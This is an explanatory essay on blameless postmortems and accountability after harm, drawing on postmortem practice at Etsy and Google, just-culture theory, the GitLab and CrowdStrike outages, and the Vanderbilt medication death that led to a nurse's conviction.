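# Blameless Postmortems and Accountability for Harm from AI Systems

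## Blameless review and the meanings of accountability

A blameless postmortem is a written review that looks for the systemic causes of a failure and exempts the people involved from punishment for honest mistakes. Software companies hold them after outages and data loss. They borrowed the idea from aviation and medicine, where hiding a mistake can kill people. AI companies now publish reports in much the same style on their own failures, including failures that hurt people outside the company.

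In a blameless review, a company gives up punishment to get a fuller account of what went wrong. The engineer who typed the wrong command usually knows more about the failure than anyone else, but has good reason to say little if speaking could mean losing a job. The people harmed had no part in this exchange. They may read a careful report that names nobody, learn that everyone involved still works at the company, and conclude that no one has answered for what happened to them. Part of the disagreement arises because "accountability" covers several separate duties.

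### How the review works

John Allspaw described the method in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a 2012 essay on the online marketplace's engineering blog. Engineers whose actions contributed to an accident give a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Allspaw asks for expectations and assumptions as well as actions because the engineers' actions made sense to them at the time, and reviewers have not explained the accident until they can say why.

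*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), describes how the company made blameless postmortems routine. Teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem. Typical triggers are downtime beyond a set threshold, any data loss, a slow recovery, or a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem by hand. The team then records the incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, the root causes and the follow-up work. Senior engineers check that the draft's impact assessment is complete and its root cause goes deep enough. The document then goes to a wider audience inside the company.

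A review's findings depend a lot on who runs the meeting. Etsy (2016), introducing a guide for facilitators, retold a real debriefing about a nine-minute outage. An engineer apologised and said he had not been paying attention, and the group was ready to write down "engineer error". The facilitator instead asked him to go back through the steps before the release. Two colleagues had approved the change, the automatic tests had run, and the engineer had checked the results page. He read that zero tests had failed, but eight had, because the page's small italic typeface and slashed zeros made an eight look like a zero. Most people in the room had misread it too, and the page would have stayed the same if the meeting had stopped at the apology.

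Etsy and Google differ somewhat on the purpose of a postmortem meeting. Etsy puts learning ahead of fixing and is wary of searching for a "root" cause, because a team tends to stop looking once it has settled on one. Google regards a postmortem without action items as ineffective. Its later chapter of the same title, in a companion workbook, requires each action item to have an owner, a tracking number, a priority and a verifiable end state. An alert that fires when a given share of machines goes offline would meet these requirements, but a resolution to make people less error-prone would not.

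The workbook's main example is an incident at Google. A procedure for retiring one rack of servers had partly failed, and engineers ran it again. The software looked up the rack's active machines and got an empty list, because the first run had already dealt with them. A bug made it treat the empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines", and within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Few users noticed the slower connections, though reinstalling the machines took two days. Blaming the engineers who reran the procedure would have left the bug in place. A similar incident happened three years later, and Google says the earlier repairs greatly limited it.

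It is hard to tell how much blamelessness itself contributes. Google credits its postmortem culture with fewer outages but gives no figures. *How to run a blameless postmortem*, by the software company Atlassian, describes one case in which an engineer's mistake in a configuration file took the whole company down for 45 minutes. The review led to an automatic check on such files, and the engineer stayed, but a company that had reprimanded the engineer could have installed the same check. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) cites results from a related practice, a Swedish scheme for reporting incidents at work. The scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but did not significantly reduce accidents. When workers also had training in recognising critical incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56%, but accidents stayed as frequent as before.

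### From punishment to silence

Allspaw argues that punishment creates a cycle of errors. When an engineer contributes to a failure and managers punish, shame or retrain that engineer, engineers as a group trust managers less and stop volunteering details of what they did and saw. Managers then know less about how the work actually gets done, and engineers hear less about latent weaknesses in the system. More errors follow from causes nobody has identified, and the cycle repeats with another engineer.

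Evidence from hospitals gives some support to the idea that fear of punishment keeps people from reporting errors. The physician Lucian Leape told the US Congress in the late 1990s that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors, and that punishment was the greatest single obstacle to preventing them. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (David Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, starts from that testimony. James Reason lists other deterrents besides fear, such as the extra work of filing a report and the suspicion that managers will do nothing with it. An organisation that stopped punishing people altogether could therefore still receive few reports if it never acted on them.

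*No Blame No Gain?*, by the philosophers Parker and Davies (2020), distinguishes two claims about blame. Blame may be unsafe, because it leads people to hide information, and it may also be unjust, because the system left the person little chance of doing better. Allspaw's loop supports only the claim about safety. It is as much a reason not to punish a careless engineer as a blameless one, and it leaves open what either of them deserves.

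### Frontline staff and decision-makers

Frontline staff are the people whose actions directly precede a failure, such as a nurse, an on-call engineer or a test driver. Decision-makers set the budgets, deadlines, rules and safeguards within which frontline staff work. Safety researchers often call these groups the "sharp end" and the "blunt end" respectively. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasts a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness, with a system approach, which examines working conditions and builds defences against error. Blame tends to fall on frontline staff because they took the last visible action. Blaming them is also convenient because, as Reason noted, it deflects blame from the organisation as a whole.

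Shifting an inquiry from the nurse to the system should bring in the decision-makers, since they largely made the system, but the inquiry often stops before it reaches them. Google's rule against indicting any individual or team protects a director as fully as an engineer, and its reviewers assume, before looking at the facts, that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. In the workbook's example, a vice-president tells a meeting that somebody must have known the plan was bad, and asks why nobody listened to that person. The recommended reply turns this into a general question about warning signs and why "we" might have dismissed them. This keeps the meeting calm, but it drops the question of who received the warning and overruled it, which an injured outsider would very much want to know. Parker and Davies make the same objection, that no-blame cultures treat the system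 as though it had no people in it.

*Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* (2025), a study of British services that were adopting system-based investigation, warns that frontline staff may still feel blamed even with the new method.

### Four duties

Accountability after harm consists of four duties: to explain what happened, to accept sanction, to compensate the people harmed, and to fix the cause. An organisation can perform any of them and neglect the rest.

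Harmed people's requests fit this list fairly well. *Patient expectations of fair complaint handling in hospitals* summarises two surveys. Of 491 people who had made complaints, 90% wanted to spare others a similar incident and 80% wanted staff to know what had happened and how it had affected them. Half wanted an apology, and only 9% wanted compensation. In the other survey, of 227 patients who had gone to medical negligence solicitors, two thirds wanted money. Much of that gap must come from who was surveyed, since people who want money go to solicitors. But about 90% of the second group also wanted an explanation, wanted the doctors to realise what they had done, and did not want it to happen to anyone else. A patient who helped to write *Patient-informed exploration of the aftermath of a diagnostic problem or mistake* (2024) described a malpractice suit as the last resort of people who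 see no other way to have the mishap recognised.

Of the four duties, a blameless postmortem by itself settles only individual sanction, which it rules out for honest error. It normally includes an explanation written for colleagues, and the company decides whether outsiders ever read it. It also lists repairs, which the company may or may not carry out. It does not cover compensation.

Each duty can also fall on a person or on a company. Marx, an engineer and lawyer, said in a 2007 interview with the patient-safety site PSNet, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, that surgeons answer for the quality of their choices and the organisation answers for the harm to the patient. In his primer, Marx likewise argues for keeping compensation separate from discipline, and cites New Zealand, where a public scheme pays for medical injuries and the criminal system deals with reckless practitioners.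 A company may therefore excuse its engineer completely and still owe its customers money and an explanation.

*What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* (Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods, 2015) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's list of what an accountability system needs: clear standards, identified people responsible for meeting them, and a forum that can question those people, pass judgement and impose consequences. The closest thing to a forum in Google's postmortem procedure is a group of the company's senior engineers, who judge whether the document is complete. They have no power over the company, and the group includes no customers.

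### Just culture and the line between error and recklessness

Reason emphasized systems but still called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". A few unsafe acts are egregious, and workers who see reckless colleagues go unpunished stop believing in the disciplinary system. The alternative is a just culture, a policy that protects honest error but not recklessness, intended harm or concealment. Aviation had early versions of this policy, which spared pilots some penalties if they reported their own mistakes.

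Reason offers a decision tree for finding the line, applied to one unsafe act at a time. A person who intended both the act and the harm has committed something like sabotage, which is probably a matter for the courts. Alcohol or drug use suggests high culpability, though somewhat less if the person was treating an illness. Knowingly breaking a safety procedure may be reckless if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Otherwise, the system induced the violation.

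For the ordinary errors that remain, Reason borrows Neil Johnston's "substitution test", in which reviewers imagine someone with comparable training and experience in the person's place, facing events as they appeared at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. Reason would also ask the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake. Failing the test does not establish guilt, because poor training or selection may explain the failure, and negligence becomes a possibility only after reviewers have ruled those out. Reason estimates, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

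Marx sorts conduct into three kinds by the choice behind it. Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit, and the response is to console. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is all right, as when a nurse skips the second identity check because the patient is familiar, and the response is to coach. Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, as a drunk driver does, and the response is to punish. Marx's 2001 primer used four categories, including intentional rule violations, but Marx already thought that breaking a rule was a poor guide to guilt. One US airline had found knowing violations of company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, and most were habits that the workforce did not realise were dangerous.

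Marx argues that the outcome of an error should not affect discipline at all. His primer describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses 5 points for a medication error if the patient came to no harm and 70 if the patient died. Nurses could be dismissed for more than 55 points, so a death was enough by itself. An intoxicated nurse whose patient came to no harm might have scored between 10 and 20.

A hypothetical company keeps appointment records for dental clinics. Late one night, its on-call engineer tries to delete an obsolete test copy, but picks the wrong entry from a list of nearly identical names and destroys a day's bookings for forty clinics.

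Suppose the engineer misread the name. Colleagues look at the list and admit that they could have done the same, so the engineer passes the substitution test. Marx would call this human error, and somebody should change the names. Now suppose that company rules require a second engineer to confirm every deletion, and this one skipped the step, as everyone on the night shift does, because no second engineer is on duty. The engineer knowingly broke an unworkable rule, but any substitute on that shift would probably have done so too, and under Reason's tree the fault lies with the system. Marx would probably class it as at-risk behaviour, coach the engineer and look at the staffing. Finally, suppose that a colleague warned that the entry looked like the live one, and the engineer deleted it anyway to get home sooner. Few peers would say they might have done that, and in Marx's terms it is reckless,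 even if a backup restored every booking within a minute.

The clinics have lost the same bookings each time. Neither test helps to decide what the company owes them.

### Dekker's restorative view

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks that tests of this kind start with the wrong questions. In a retributive just culture, according to Dekker's *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (2024), people first ask which rule was broken, how serious the breach was and what the consequence should be. In a restorative one, they first ask who was hurt, what those people need and who is obliged to meet that need. Restorative accountability means telling what happened and learning from it, rather than being punished for it. In *A new Just Culture algorithm* (2013), Dekker calls this forward-looking accountability, which means deciding what to do about the problem, who will do it, and who will check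 that it worked.

Under Dekker's scheme, customers or patients are owed information, restitution and reassurance that the failure will not recur. The practitioner, whom Dekker counts as a "second victim", should get support and a way back into the job, and in return should tell the truth, express remorse and help prevent a repeat. The scheme is therefore not simply lenient. An engineer cleared by the substitution test has nothing further to do under that test, but might still have to meet the clinics under Dekker's scheme.

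Dekker's strongest objection to just culture concerns power. In another PSNet interview, *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker* (2013), Dekker said that drawing up three categories is easy, but somebody then has to decide which one a colleague's conduct belongs in. Dekker cited research by Terry von Thaden in US hospitals, where doctors typically found the results of such procedures just and nurses typically found them unjust. Dekker proposed mixing ranks, so that a theatre nurse helps to judge a surgeon.

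Dekker treats punishment as an absolute last resort, to be used only after every systemic explanation has failed, because managers will otherwise punish people before fixing the workload or the equipment. But a determined investigator can nearly always find one more systemic cause. Robert Wachter, who was interviewing Dekker, replied that perfecting the system might take an unreasonable amount of money and time. He and Peter Pronovost had earlier argued that "no blame" should not protect clinicians who ignore safety standards. The choice between retribution and restoration may also be less stark than the paired lists suggest. *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, a set of training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization, allows that retribution might be part of restoration, and some of the people harmed will surely think so.

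### The charge of freedom from consequences

Other critics think blamelessness has become an excuse. *Blameful Post-Mortems*, a post on Stay SaaSy, a blog about running software companies, argues that many firms took the idea to mean that nobody faces consequences when things break. The post contrasts software with aviation and medicine, which deal with rare catastrophes and where official bodies change the rules afterwards. A typical software incident is a five-minute outage, and such outages happen weekly. Nobody risks prison over them, and teams sometimes forget the follow-up work. The post therefore argues that software companies must rely on personal ownership to do what regulation does in aviation and medicine.

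Every incident must be somebody's fault, because preventing it was either someone's job or nobody's. If it was nobody's, the fault lies with the leader who left the job unassigned. A person or team at fault may face no penalty if they could not have been expected to prevent the incident. But an engineer who pushes out a release during a freeze to look good in a performance review, and takes the service down for two days, should lose their job.

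Stay SaaSy answers Allspaw's loop by saying that hiding information is itself a sacking offence. This answer is weak because the threat works only when someone discovers the concealment. Stay SaaSy's argument from low stakes doesn't cover software that can seriously injure people, for which the comparison with aviation that it rejects is a good one. Defenders of blameless review also dispute Stay SaaSy's description of the practice. Atlassian replies that its reviews may well identify who made the mistake, and rule out only shaming and firing. Google assigns an owner to each repair, whereas Stay SaaSy wants an owner for the failure.

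Parker and Davies take a position between the camps. They hold that people are responsible for an error if they could have foreseen the harm and had enough control to avoid it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a senior doctor may bear more responsibility than a junior one for the same decision. Blame adds a judgement that the person's character or motives are seriously flawed, and that judgement is often unfair. A responsible person may still have to apologise, retrain or make amends. Parker and Davies write about clinicians, but the same conditions apply to decision-makers. A manager who knew that every deletion needed two engineers but rostered only one may bear more responsibility for the clinics' lost bookings than the engineer who picked the wrong name.

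## Two software outages: GitLab in 2017 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab deleted the wrong database, much as the engineer in the dental-clinic example did. GitLab runs a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it, and the deletion took the site down for about 18 hours. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Each company published a detailed review within three weeks of its outage. CrowdStrike then faced a congressional hearing and several lawsuits, where outsiders raised questions that its review had not addressed.

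### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab.com ran on one primary database, with a secondary copy standing by in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the trouble to a surge in load that evening. Spam probably caused part of the surge, and an automatic job deleting a GitLab employee's account caused another part. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab's system for handling such reports made it easy to miss that the deletion was a mistake. The secondary fell so far behind the primary that engineers had to rebuild it by hand, by emptying its data directory and copying everything from the primary.

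The copying tool hung and printed nothing. The tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's documentation made that clear, and the colleague who later explained it was not around that night. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer guessed that leftover files were blocking the copy and deleted the directory again, this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two. In its first account of the incident, GitLab reported that about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained.

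GitLab was supposed to have four ways to recover the data. The secondary database could not be used because the engineers had just emptied it. A daily backup should have been in Amazon's cloud storage, but the storage was empty because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error. The system emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The third method was to take snapshots of the database servers' entire disks, but GitLab had never turned it on because staff assumed the other backups were enough.

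That left the daily snapshots meant for filling a test environment, and the latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old. By chance, an engineer had taken one by hand about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated experiment. GitLab's first account shows that the engineer who deleted the database was the one who had taken this snapshot, which saved about 18 hours of users' work.

Copying the snapshot back took around 18 hours because the test environment ran on slow disks that GitLab had chosen mainly to save money. Users permanently lost about six hours of changes, which GitLab estimated at roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Their code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

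### Names and owners in GitLab's review

The postmortem refers to "an engineer" or "one of the engineers" throughout. The working notes that GitLab made public during the recovery included the name of the person who deleted the data. That engineer had typed it in and did not mind, but GitLab decided to redact names in future because others might. This changed GitLab's practice from two months earlier, when the timeline in its *Database Outage on 2016/11/28 when project_authorizations had too much bloat* identified staff by their usernames.

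The postmortem contains nothing about whether GitLab disciplined the engineer. Reason's substitution test would probably have ruled out discipline, since the two machines' addresses differed by a single digit and one planned repair was to show more clearly on screen which machine an engineer was using. The chief executive is the only person who accepts responsibility by role, apologising both personally and on the company's behalf.

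GitLab looked for causes by repeatedly asking "why" about the previous answer. When it asked why nobody had regularly tested the backups, it concluded that the procedure had no owner, so testing it was nobody's job. That is a failure of management, and under Stay SaaSy's rule it belongs to the leader who left the job unassigned. GitLab did not go on to ask who that leader was.

The postmortem lists 15 follow-up tasks, 13 of them with a tracking number. None has a named person or a date beside it, so the published list falls short of the standard in Google's workbook. One of the two tasks without a number is to assign an owner for data durability, which had lacked one.

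GitLab explained its outage to outsiders unusually well. It streamed the recovery on YouTube to as many as 5,000 viewers at once, and Increment's *The benefits of transparency* reports that GitLab then changed its on-call instructions to have every severe outage streamed. This openness also brought GitLab free expert advice. In EnterpriseDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017), published the next day, a developer of the database software thanked GitLab for posting the details and suggested that a recently fixed bug might have slowed the copying between its databases.

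### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and watches for signs of attack. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike issues full releases of Falcon and, between them, sends out small files of detection rules to protect customers quickly against new threats. It released a faulty rules file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

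CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a new type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed because every test and every early rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. One of the rules in the July file did need that value. An automatic checker approved the rule because it was designed on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21. On customers' machines, Falcon then read past the end of its 20-item list into memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

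Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the disruption affected 1.3 million customers and cost the airline $500 million. Hospital computers failed too, and Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments for the day. By 29 July, the number of working Windows installations was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike.

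### Where CrowdStrike's analysis stops

The analysis contains six findings, and the first five concern code and testing:

- No check compared the number of fields with the number of values when CrowdStrike built the software.
- No check stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list while it was running.
- The tests covered too few kinds of rule.
- The automatic checker relied on a wrong assumption.
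- CrowdStrike tested each new type of rule in the component that would run it, but did not repeat the test for each new rule.

The sixth finding reads in full: "Each Template Instance should be deployed in a staged rollout." A template instance is a single detection rule, and a staged rollout sends an update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. Because the finding is worded as a recommendation, readers have to infer that CrowdStrike had not been staging these updates. The analysis describes at length how full software releases were tested, but does not explain why rule files, which could crash the same machines, were tested less. Somebody at CrowdStrike had presumably weighed speed against safety and chosen speed. The analysis does not identify who that was, whether anyone objected, or what the extra protection would have cost.

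CrowdStrike's analysis covers only code, testing and release procedure, and its findings name no employee, role or management decision. The company apologizes as "we" in its *Executive Summary* (2024).

CrowdStrike was much better than GitLab on deadlines, because it gave dates that customers could hold it to, while GitLab only listed what it intended to do. CrowdStrike's check on the number of fields was working by 27 July. The missing memory check was ready on 25 July and due to reach all affected versions by 9 August, and the corrected checker was due by 19 August. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive rule files, and hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

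### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress asked CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify. The company sent Adam Meyers, a senior vice-president responsible for tracking attackers. He apologised to a House subcommittee in September 2024 and gave much the same technical explanation.

Shareholders led by New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, tried to hold CrowdStrike's decision-makers responsible. They alleged that the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team", as Insurance Journal reported. They also accused Kurtz and the company's president, Michael Sentonas, of creating a culture that put speed first to maximise profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026).

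Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit in January 2026. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company* (2026), the shareholders had made an adequate case that two statements were misleading, but had not shown a strong likelihood that anyone meant to deceive investors. The shareholders did not appeal, and CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report of March 2026, describes the judgment as final. Securities law concerns whether executives misled investors, so Pitman did not have to decide whether CrowdStrike tested its updates properly, and the allegations about testing and culture remain unproved.

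Other shareholders sued CrowdStrike's officers and directors on the company's behalf. CrowdStrike said in its June 2026 quarterly report that courts had dismissed the last of these suits by mid-April. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked for information about the outage and about how the company recorded revenue from some customers. CrowdStrike mentioned no penalty in the report.

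Delta's lawsuit has the best chance of showing how CrowdStrike decided to release its updates. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let much of it go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence, or carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. Stempel, in Reuters, quoted her point that, on Delta's account, a test on one computer would have caught the error. In June 2026 the parties were still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and news outlets had reported no further ruling by early December. The internal documents Delta obtains could supply what the root cause analysis lacks, but the public may never see them if the companies settle.

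CrowdStrike has a partial defence, because other airlines had the same software crash and recovered faster. In CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help. If they are right, whoever set Delta's technology budget shares some responsibility for the stranded passengers, though that would not excuse CrowdStrike's release of an untested rule.

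### Who paid

CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters up to April 2026, after insurance. Little of that can have gone to customer settlements, because CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover them entirely. It also gave customers "commitment packages". Delta puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, but the Australian radio station 2LT reported that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects Georgia law to limit any damages to a few million dollars.

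Insurers are now arguing over losses at other airlines. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) describes one dispute, in which United Airlines' cyber insurer wants a court to rule that it owes the airline nothing. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

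Passengers had less bargaining power. Some sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal court in Texas dismissed the case, and the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. Passengers could also seek compensation from the airline. The US Transportation Department investigated Delta's treatment of passengers but closed the case without penalties because it decided the airline had compensated them adequately, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). In 2025, a judge had ruled that Delta must face a class action from people who say it wrongly refused them full refunds.

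### Small, reversible and covered by contract

Blameless reports may work in software because the harm is usually small and reversible, and falls on customers whose contracts give them a remedy. GitLab's outage fits this fairly well. Losing a comment or a task list is annoying, but the six hours of lost work were never recovered, and without a lucky snapshot the loss would have covered nearly four times as long.

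Nearly all the computers hit by the CrowdStrike outage were working again within ten days, but that did not undo the missed flights or postponed operations. Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike, and a court has allowed its lawsuit to proceed, but the passengers and patients had no contract with the company.

Both outages are famous because they were unusually bad, so the claim could still be true of the five-minute failures that make up most of a software company's incidents. But nobody can tell in advance which kind of failure an update will cause. CrowdStrike released the July file as a routine update, and had released several earlier rules of the same type without problems.

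CrowdStrike's outage did more harm than GitLab's, but its technical explanation is as precise about the fault and more precise about the repairs. GitLab, however, admitted to buying slow disks to save money and to leaving nobody in charge of testing backups, and CrowdStrike admitted nothing comparable. CrowdStrike published its analysis on 6 August, a week after the first shareholder suit and a day after the first passenger suit. An admission that managers had traded safety for speed would have helped the plaintiffs. If the company wrote anything franker for itself, it may be protected by legal privilege, which can keep documents prepared for lawyers out of court. Legal risk is only a plausible explanation for the difference between two cases, and GitLab was already an exceptionally open company. If it is right, companies will explain management decisions least after the most harmful failures.

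### Whether the repairs prevent repeats

GitLab published its postmortem ten days after the outage and CrowdStrike its analysis after eighteen, too early for either to show whether its fixes worked. CrowdStrike wrote that the July scenario was "now incapable of recurring". That is believable, but it covers only this particular mismatch, which counting the fields prevents. Staged rollout should do more good, because it limits the damage from faults nobody has anticipated.

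GitLab's outage of November 2016 shows that reviewing one failure may do little to prepare engineers for the next. Engineers traced that outage to a bloated database table and cleaned it up. Two months later the database was overloaded again, for different reasons, and this time the engineers needed backups that were missing. The first review solved the immediate problem but gave them no particular reason to check whether they could restore a lost database.

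Companies recommend postmortems confidently on thin evidence. To find out whether they work, researchers would have to follow many of them, count how many promised repairs staff completed, and compare how often similar failures recurred with and without a review. Neither GitLab nor CrowdStrike gave such figures, and Google's main example is a single incident that recurred in a milder form.

GitLab did start a public web page that shows the state of its backups, which let outsiders check one repair. When the postmortem came out, the newest regular backup on that page was three days old, because engineers had suspended them while they rebuilt the secondary.

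## Two clinicians convicted after fatal errors

Clinicians' mistakes can kill, and prosecutors occasionally bring charges, whereas an engineer who makes a bad mistake risks dismissal at worst. Juries convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, and Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in the English city of Leicester, after each made errors in the care of a patient who died. Both hospitals also had serious faults, and no manager at either one stood trial.

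### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, aged 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was getting better and staff were preparing to send her home, according to Michigan Public's *Former nurse found guilty in accidental injection death of 75-year-old patient* (2022). She first needed a full-body scan, and because she was claustrophobic, a doctor prescribed Versed, a sedative.

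Federal inspectors reconstructed the next hour in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The doctor's order entered the system at 2:47 pm, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. Vaught went to a computerised drug cabinet and typed "VE". She did not find Versed because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, and Versed's is midazolam. She then used the override, a function meant for urgent cases that lets a nurse take drugs no pharmacist has approved for the patient. She typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. At 2:59 she took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

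Several things could have alerted Vaught to the error. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that she had to mix herself. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without looking again at the name. The vial's red top had a warning in capitals that it held a paralysing agent. She did look for a scanner in the radiology department to check the drug against the patient's wristband, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022), but Vanderbilt had not yet introduced bar-code scanning there.

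Vaught gave the injection and left for another task in the emergency department. Murphey went unwatched for as long as 30 minutes, according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*. Staff restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died early the next morning after doctors removed her breathing tube.

Vaught learned of the mix-up when a colleague showed her the bag containing the used vial. She told inspectors that she went straight back to the patient's room and told the doctors it was her mistake.

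### What the hospital told outsiders

Vanderbilt was much less open than its nurse. It told the family about the error, according to its statement in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. But it fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death in public. It also did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. The death certificate listed the cause as natural.

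The county medical examiner, who investigates unusual deaths, declined the case. An official there told inspectors that the Vanderbilt doctor who phoned had blamed Murphey's death on the bleeding in her brain and called any drug error "hearsay". WBIR reported a hospital spokesman's response that staff had made the call within 40 minutes, in good faith, on the information they could confirm. That defence is not very convincing, because a doctor had written in Murphey's notes at 6:36 the previous evening that a wrong drug might have contributed to her collapse.

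A Vanderbilt working group met on 19 January 2018, and by 1 March nurses could no longer get vecuronium through the override. The group kept a similar drug, rocuronium, on the override list because it judged that a delay in an emergency would be more dangerous. A good review should record this kind of trade-off, but other hospitals with similar cabinets had no way to learn from it.

After an anonymous tip in October 2018, inspectors found that Vanderbilt's policy classed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but gave no guidance on monitoring patients who received it, and that the hospital's own review had not thoroughly analysed all the causes. The government threatened to end Vanderbilt's Medicare agreement on 9 December, which would have ended federal payment for treating older patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after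 fatal medication error*.

The hospital produced a correction plan within weeks. It required nurses to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug, and a second person to check the drug. Staff had to monitor patients after giving them high-risk drugs, and doctors had to give the medical examiner the details of any medication error. The government accepted the plan and the payments continued. The inspectors, who had power over the hospital's income, had obtained a fuller set of changes than the hospital's private review.

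Some of the fixes spread beyond Vanderbilt, which a review kept inside the hospital would not have achieved. Omnicell, which makes drug cabinets, added an optional five-letter minimum for searches in 2020, and its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022, according to EBSCO.

### What the nurse, the hospital and its managers faced

Tennessee's health department decided in October 2018 to take no action against Vaught, but reversed itself the next year, after prosecutors had charged her. The nursing board revoked her licence, and an appeals court later upheld the revocation, as Wethington reported.

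At Vaught's trial in March 2022, Ramona Smith, a state investigator called by the prosecution, testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility". One of the department's lawyers said it had not disciplined the hospital because it could do so only for gross negligence. Smith had investigated only Vaught's error. She found it odd that a death after a drug error could be called "natural", but she did not investigate whether anyone had committed a crime by calling it that.

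Vanderbilt paid a settlement, underwent an inspection and changed its procedures, but received no penalty. Its managers had to carry out the correction plan. None faced charges, and the public record does not identify who decided not to tell the regulators. The person who admitted the error immediately was convicted of a felony, although a just culture is supposed to protect honest error and not concealment.

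Prosecutors said they were indicting one careless nurse, not her profession. They argued that Vaught had ignored her training and repeated warnings, then abandoned a patient. Chad Jackson, an assistant district attorney, compared her to a drunk driver but said she was worse, as if she had driven with her eyes closed. Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that she had made an honest mistake and was a scapegoat for Vanderbilt's faulty systems. He also questioned the cause of death. The medical examiner had blamed vecuronium, but acknowledged that he did not know how much Murphey had received and that a small dose might not have killed her.

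The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide and convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation, after which the court would wipe the conviction from her record, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Prosecutors had not opposed probation.

The Murpheys disagreed about punishment. Michael Murphey told the court that his mother had been forgiving and would not have wanted Vaught in prison, but that his father wanted the maximum sentence. His father went to the cemetery three or four times a week to sit and cry. Vaught apologised to the family for the error and for a public campaign that had made them relive it.

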